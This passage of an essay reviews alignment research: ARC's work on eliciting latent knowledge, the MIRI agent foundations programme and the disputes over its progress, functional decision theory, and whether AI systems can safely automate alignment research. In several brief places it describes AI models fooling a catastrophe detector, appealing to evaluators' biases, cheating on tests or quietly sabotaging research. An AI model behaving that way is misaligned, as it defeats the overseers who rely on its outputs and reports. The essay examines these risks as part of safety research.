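ARC's questions have become more precise but have moved further from ELK, which was about a system that knows something its overseers can't see. *Competing with sampling* assumes a "catastrophe detector" that judges the model's outputs, and Neyman points out that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. This problem is close to the burglar and the camera, but he treats it as mostly outside the scope of the sampling work. Mechanistic anomaly detection was meant to deal with such deception, but in the June 2026 account, the ARC researcher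 wrote that nobody had managed to turn it into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture" and that it was mostly on hold. Outside experts can judge ARC's estimates for random networks but not yet its question about deception, because nobody has stated it precisely enough.

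## The dispute over whether agent foundations made progress

Complexity theorists can check a theorem about debate without forming an opinion of the field that motivated it, but funders and young researchers need such an opinion. They have disagreed for years about whether agent foundations achieved anything. MIRI has assessed its own research more than once, and its best-known assessment is easy to misread.

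### What MIRI concluded about its own research

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the mostly unpublished research MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". The goal was to find a way to build alignable AI without gradient descent, the training method behind modern machine learning. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the research to make it their main effort. He did not know whether it had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject was too hard or because the underlying theory was wrong.

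MIRI was more positive about its public work. It picked out two theories as the most interesting of the year, both of which continued the older programme. One was Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames, which concerns the boundary between an agent and its environment. Standard models take this boundary as given. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each way the agent could be, a column for each way the environment could be, and the resulting world in each cell. Researchers can draw several tables for the same worlds, each with the boundary in a different place, and study how the tables relate.

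The other theory, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, is for an agent whose hypotheses may all be false. Roughly, the agent keeps a set of probability distributions and judges each action by the least favourable one. If it knows only that a coin lands heads between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, a ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth 40 cents to it.

MIRI gave up agent foundations later and for a different reason. It began to cut back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and moved towards governance and public advocacy in 2023, according to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024). In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development. Its leaders thought the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress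 compared with what was needed.

In June 2024 the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI to work independently. MIRI announced this in its newsletter, *MIRI updates*, and praised the team for "some stellar work". But Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that such research would produce significant results soon enough, given how fast AI was advancing. A MIRI employee commented that he still thought it was good that the research existed. One reader asked for a postmortem of the programme. Another wondered why MIRI would not pay for theory if it wanted a halt to AI development, since a halt is meant to gain time for research.

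MIRI's decision to close its agent foundations team was mainly about timing. A theory that needs thirty years can't help someone who expects dangerous AI in five, but it may be very valuable if AI development slows or stops. The closure is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the theorems but stronger evidence about their relevance, because Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and were more inclined than most to see its value.

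In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a potential donor asked how MIRI could tell which of its projects had succeeded and whether their goals had been worthwhile. An employee, speaking for himself, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. Such influence is Tao's test of good mathematics, but it is weaker evidence here because an idea can spread among people who share an assumption that none of them has tested.

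### Four kinds of progress

People who disagree about the record often have different achievements in mind.

- **Theorems proved.** Agent foundations researchers have proved a fair number, and the argument over any one of them usually ends once somebody has checked it carefully. The 2016 reviewers did not think that most of the ones they saw were hard.
- **Problems made precise.** Before 2015 nobody had stated the shutdown problem formally, and philosophers outside MIRI now publish theorems about it. The programme does best by this measure, which Yudkowsky had favoured in 2016.
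- **Confusion reduced.** The evidence for this is mostly testimony. When MIRI asked Demski for his highlights of 2020, he said that one essay made a small technical point but reflected an important shift in perspective. He said that readers could take another as merely explaining logical induction, but that it also pointed to such a shift. A reader who has not made the shift cannot easily tell whether it is an advance.
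- **Safer systems.** When Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defended the field, about two dozen comments followed. None of them named an AI system that one of its theorems had made safer.

The first three could satisfy a pure mathematician, but MIRI wanted them as a means to the fourth. Its leaders could therefore admire the team's work and still stop funding it.

### Is intelligence more like momentum or fitness?

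In September 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave the name "realism about rationality" to an assumption that he thought lay behind agent foundations. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate, he described it as a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can write a short formula for it, because it depends on an organism's whole body and surroundings. If intelligence resembles fitness, an elegant theory of ideal agents might help very little with any real mind.

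Altair's anonymous critic in 2025 quoted an exchange from the earlier debate. A reader had imagined two groups of early astronomers, one insisting that the planets follow a simple shape, the circle, and the other that nature is too messy for formulas. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors find the laws of planetary motion. Ngo replied that planets are unusually easy to describe mathematically. Sociologists studying what makes people happy, or investors predicting which companies will succeed, can make progress by experiment and observation, whereas a theorist in those fields might spend years on increasingly elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications.

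According to the wiki page, people disagree even about what the dispute is. Some who valued MIRI's research denied that it depended on anything like the realism Ngo had criticised. Ngo later wrote in the comments on *Agent foundations* that his position had changed "dramatically over the last few years" and that he now basically endorsed that realism. He thought people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

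His comment cites no new theorem or experiment, and when a reader asked for an explanation, he linked to the closest thing he had to one. Mathematicians also change their minds about conjectures before anyone has a proof, but they expect a proof or counterexample to settle the matter eventually. Ngo was asking whether a good theory of intelligence exists. Only finding one would clearly answer that question, because researchers who fail can always say they need more time.

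### Altair's comparison with Turing

Altair argued in 2025 that agent foundations is neither mathematics nor science in the usual sense. Mathematicians can study axioms that describe nothing real, while scientists fit their theories to observations. Altair wants to understand something real, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical. To him, being asked what experiments he plans is like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. Very powerful agents don't exist yet, and he thinks that nobody should build one just to study it and that current models don't show the behaviour he wants to explain. He believes people already have the information they need and only have to understand it.

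His main precedent is the theory of computation. Once people had a good definition of computation, they could prove important results without going back to observe the world. They designed the first fully general programming languages before building fully general computers, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before quantum computers existed. Altair wrote that Turing had wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers.

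Two commenters doubted Altair's version. One thought Turing's practical work grew out of his theory. The other recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing devised his machines to solve the Entscheidungsproblem. This was David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement of logic is valid. Altair replied that he was not very confident of his version.

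The correction weakens his comparison, because Hilbert had already posed a specific problem. Turing used his definition, in the same 1936 paper, to prove that the procedure Hilbert had asked for does not exist. Readers could see that the definition helped answer a question they already cared about. There is no equally precise open question that needs a definition of "agent".

Altair has also compared the field to Claude Shannon's theory of information. In a dialogue with Elizabeth about how fields acquire shared methods, he describes what success in agent foundations would look like. He expects that someone will publish a framework and everyone will think "they nailed it", as he believes they did with Turing's and Shannon's definitions. But Shannon's readers had more to go on than a sense that he was right. His 1948 paper defines a capacity, in bits per second, for every noisy channel. It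 proves that engineers can send messages almost without error at any rate below the capacity and cannot do so at any rate above it. Readers could compare a real telephone line with that limit.

Elizabeth asked whether agent foundations was reducing anyone's confusion yet, and Altair answered "Oh, no." He also said that people can feel less confused even when their beliefs make no sense. A community that measures progress by whether its members feel less confused therefore needs some other check.

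### Is elegant mathematics evidence?

In the most upvoted reply to Altair's post, the anonymous critic argued that only contact with the world can distinguish a useful mathematical model from the many similar ones that fail. People remember the pure mathematics that later found a use and forget the much larger amount that didn't. The theory of computation may be another unrepresentative success, since most informal ideas have no comparably neat definition. The critic also asked how well people or current AI models fit the description of an agent, which nobody can learn from theorems alone. If a theory supports no conclusions about either, the critic saw no reason to trust it about future systems.

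The commenter aysja replied that many basic scientific ideas began with this kind of reasoning. Aysja's examples included Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Shannon's theory, and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal", a regular structure that never simply repeats. Aysja added that most experiments also lead nowhere and that the conceptual successes have been valuable enough to make up for the failures. The critic answered that scientists had used experiments to refine those ideas and discard others.

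Schrödinger's case supports both of them. He arrived at the idea in the 1940s by reasoning about how much information a few atoms could store reliably. It was a good hypothesis, but reasoning alone could not have shown that it was true. Biologists accepted DNA as the hereditary material because of experiments and X-ray images.

Altair's replies narrow the disagreement. He said that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. But after more than three years he had no theory ready to test, and he would not be surprised to need a few more. Until he has one, outsiders cannot tell whether the work is progressing slowly or not at all.

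Cole Wyeth, an agent foundations researcher, regards a language model's ability to learn from its prompt as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, the ideal prediction method. He therefore predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting the output of randomly chosen programs without special training, and reported that they apparently were. Wyeth called the connection very loose, and someone could have made the same prediction just from knowing that language models are good at finding patterns.

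### Functional decision theory and the philosophers

Decision theory offers a better test of professional judgement than most of MIRI's subjects, because many philosophers already work on it. Their standard example is Newcomb's problem. One box contains $1,000, and a second, closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor has put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take only that box.

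If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000. Causal decision theorists still recommend taking both, because your choice cannot change what is already in the boxes. Philosophers have argued about this since 1969. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one.

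Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017. An agent that follows the theory chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside the predictor's model of the agent. The agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theorists also take one box, but they do so because they recommend whichever action would be the best news about the world.

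*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by the philosopher Ben Levinstein and Soares, defended the new theory against both rivals. It appeared in 2020 in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's leading journals. In the title case, Death has predicted which city you will be in tomorrow and will wait for you there. You are in Damascus and can pay to flee to Aleppo. A causal reasoner that expects to stay has a reason to flee, but once it expects to flee, it has a reason to stay. A functional reasoner sees that Death's prediction will match its choice either way, so it stays and saves the fare.

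Agent foundations researchers used an example about a blackmail letter to argue against evidential decision theory. A homeowner has heard that her house may have termites. An honest predictor writes to her only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and she will pay $1,000, or it has termites and she will not pay. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because paying would be evidence that the house is sound. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because paying does nothing to the termites and only people who would pay get such letters when their houses are sound.

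Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's own paper for another journal. He recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round, and the editors rejected it. He explained his objections on his blog in 2018. In one of his counterexamples to functional decision theory, you know that having children would make you miserable, and you believe that your father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If following it meant not having children, you would probably not exist. You prefer a miserable life to none, so following it means having children. But you already exist, so someone following causal decision theory in your position would stay childless and be happier.

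William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, added a starker case in 2019. You must take one of two boxes. The right one costs $100, and the left one is free but may contain a bomb. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put a bomb in the left box only if she predicted you would take the right one. She wrote a note saying she predicted this, so you know the bomb is there. Under functional decision theory, you should still take the left box, because nearly everyone whose procedure chooses left finds it empty.

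Defenders of the theory favor whichever way of deciding leaves people best off overall, and point out that almost nobody who follows theirs will ever see the bomb. MacAskill asks what someone who can see it should do. Both sides agree about the probabilities, so more calculation won't settle the dispute.

They also agree that the theory is incomplete. An agent that follows it must consider what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output. But the output of a procedure is a mathematical fact, so supposing it were different is like supposing 7 were not prime. Levinstein and Soares acknowledged that nobody had a general account of how to reason from such a supposition. MacAskill argued that people may not even be able to say whether two physical systems run the same procedure, since that can depend on how one interprets their symbols.

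Professional philosophers could therefore judge whether the proposal deserved attention and find its weak points, but they could not tell MIRI whether it was right. The *Journal of Philosophy* paper gives some support to Dewey's belief that MIRI had made a real advance in decision theory. But philosophers have not settled Newcomb's problem in half a century, so recruiting more professional judges would not be enough to settle the harder questions in agent foundations.

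### Who can recognise good work?

Yudkowsky thought that few people could judge alignment research. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay, he argued that paying millions of dollars to geniuses from other fields would not produce great alignment research. Such people had usually proved themselves in fields where everyone can quickly see which results are good, and they might not do as well without that feedback. He thought that neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad unless he evaluated it for them, and he did not have the stamina for that. If he is right, he is the only person who can reliably judge the field's work. Outsiders cannot check this claim, because they would need the judgement he says they lack.

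In *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem* (December 2024), Wentworth blamed the choice of problems. He compared most alignment researchers to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argued that they work on problems where they can make visible progress and avoid the ones that safety depends on. In his account, people who try the hard problems often get nowhere and leave, so newcomers learn from those who chose easier ones. He wanted to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc.

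Altair's anonymous critic used the same metaphor against the theorists, suggesting that they keep to areas where mathematics makes their claims look rigorous. Each accusation could be true of some researchers. Wentworth's recruits would probably make fewer mistakes in proofs and might choose harder problems, but they would have no agreed way to tell whether those were the right problems.

### When AI systems write the proofs

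These disagreements have become more urgent because AI systems can now do some of the research. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), asks how people would know whether such research was any good. In a summary of the piece, he explains that he is most optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or formal methods, and he calls the rest "conceptual". By this division, proving a theorem in agent foundations is among the easier tasks to hand over to AI, while choosing its definitions is among the hardest. In a comment on the piece, he wrote that human evaluation has a better record in sciences such as physics and biology than in philosophy or predicting the future.

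Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A reader can assess a string theory textbook by trying to follow its claims, or by checking its authors' reputation and the peer review. Readers of human research usually do some of both, because they can often assume that a colleague is trying to get things right. They have less reason to assume this about an AI system trained on people's approval. Such a system might learn to appeal to its evaluators' biases or to cheat on their tests. It might also produce arguments that leave them with no idea what to think.

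Carlsmith points out that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so developers trying to train a system to match the best human researchers would first have to decide whose judgement counts as the best. Training it on Yudkowsky's verdicts would produce a different researcher from training it on those of Open Philanthropy's advisers.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that even AI systems not intending sabotage would produce systematic errors that nobody detects, because alignment research includes many tasks that lack clear criteria and that people judge badly. One example in the paper is choosing what to measure. Researchers can't safely release an advanced AI system to see whether it does serious harm, so they have to study substitutes such as honesty. Another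 such task is deciding which lines of research deserve resources.

There have still been few attempts to use AI in agent foundations. The clearest success is Lorell's machine-checked proof about natural latents, from August 2026, because he had stated the conjecture more than a year earlier. In a March 2026 LessWrong question, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a user assumed that somebody must already have tried it, and hoped that AI models would look for insights and explain them to skilled people as well as prove theorems.

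*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (October 2026), a post by a researcher whom Ngo mentored, treats a person's present and future selves as players in a game. It discloses that its mathematics was "developed with substantial AI assistance". In ordinary games of this kind, a plan is optimal if the player can never gain by departing from it once and then returning to it. The post uses variants of this rule to define new equilibria in which a player can be stuck with a bad outcome, even though it values the future consistently. The agent that had to choose twice between a red and a green button is stuck in a similar way.

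An AI system can help prove that such equilibria have certain properties. But more theorems about the same definitions will not show whether the equilibria describe how a real mind defeats itself, because that is a question about people and machines.

Proving theorems quickly could still make definitions easier to test. The ten unplanned properties of logical induction, for example, are much of the case for its criterion. If an AI system could work out the consequences of a new definition in a day, researchers could find such support sooner, or discover that the definition implies something absurd. But readers would also learn less about an author's judgement from a proof. Someone who spends six months on a theorem presumably thinks it matters, and readers can no longer assume this when a theorem takes an afternoon.

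Until recently, researchers mostly posted on forums or submitted to journals in neighbouring fields. For example, the *Journal of Applied Logics* published a paper by Kosoy and Appel in 2020 on the same subject as the draft that had divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers. Researchers have now begun to build their own venues. ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment, first met in Berkeley in 2024 and has since started its own proceedings. Its organisers planned to pay reviewers and publish short abstracts written by them. A reviewer could use the abstract to explain what a theorem is useful for, which a certificate from Lean does not show. The reviewers will have to come from the same small group that writes the papers.
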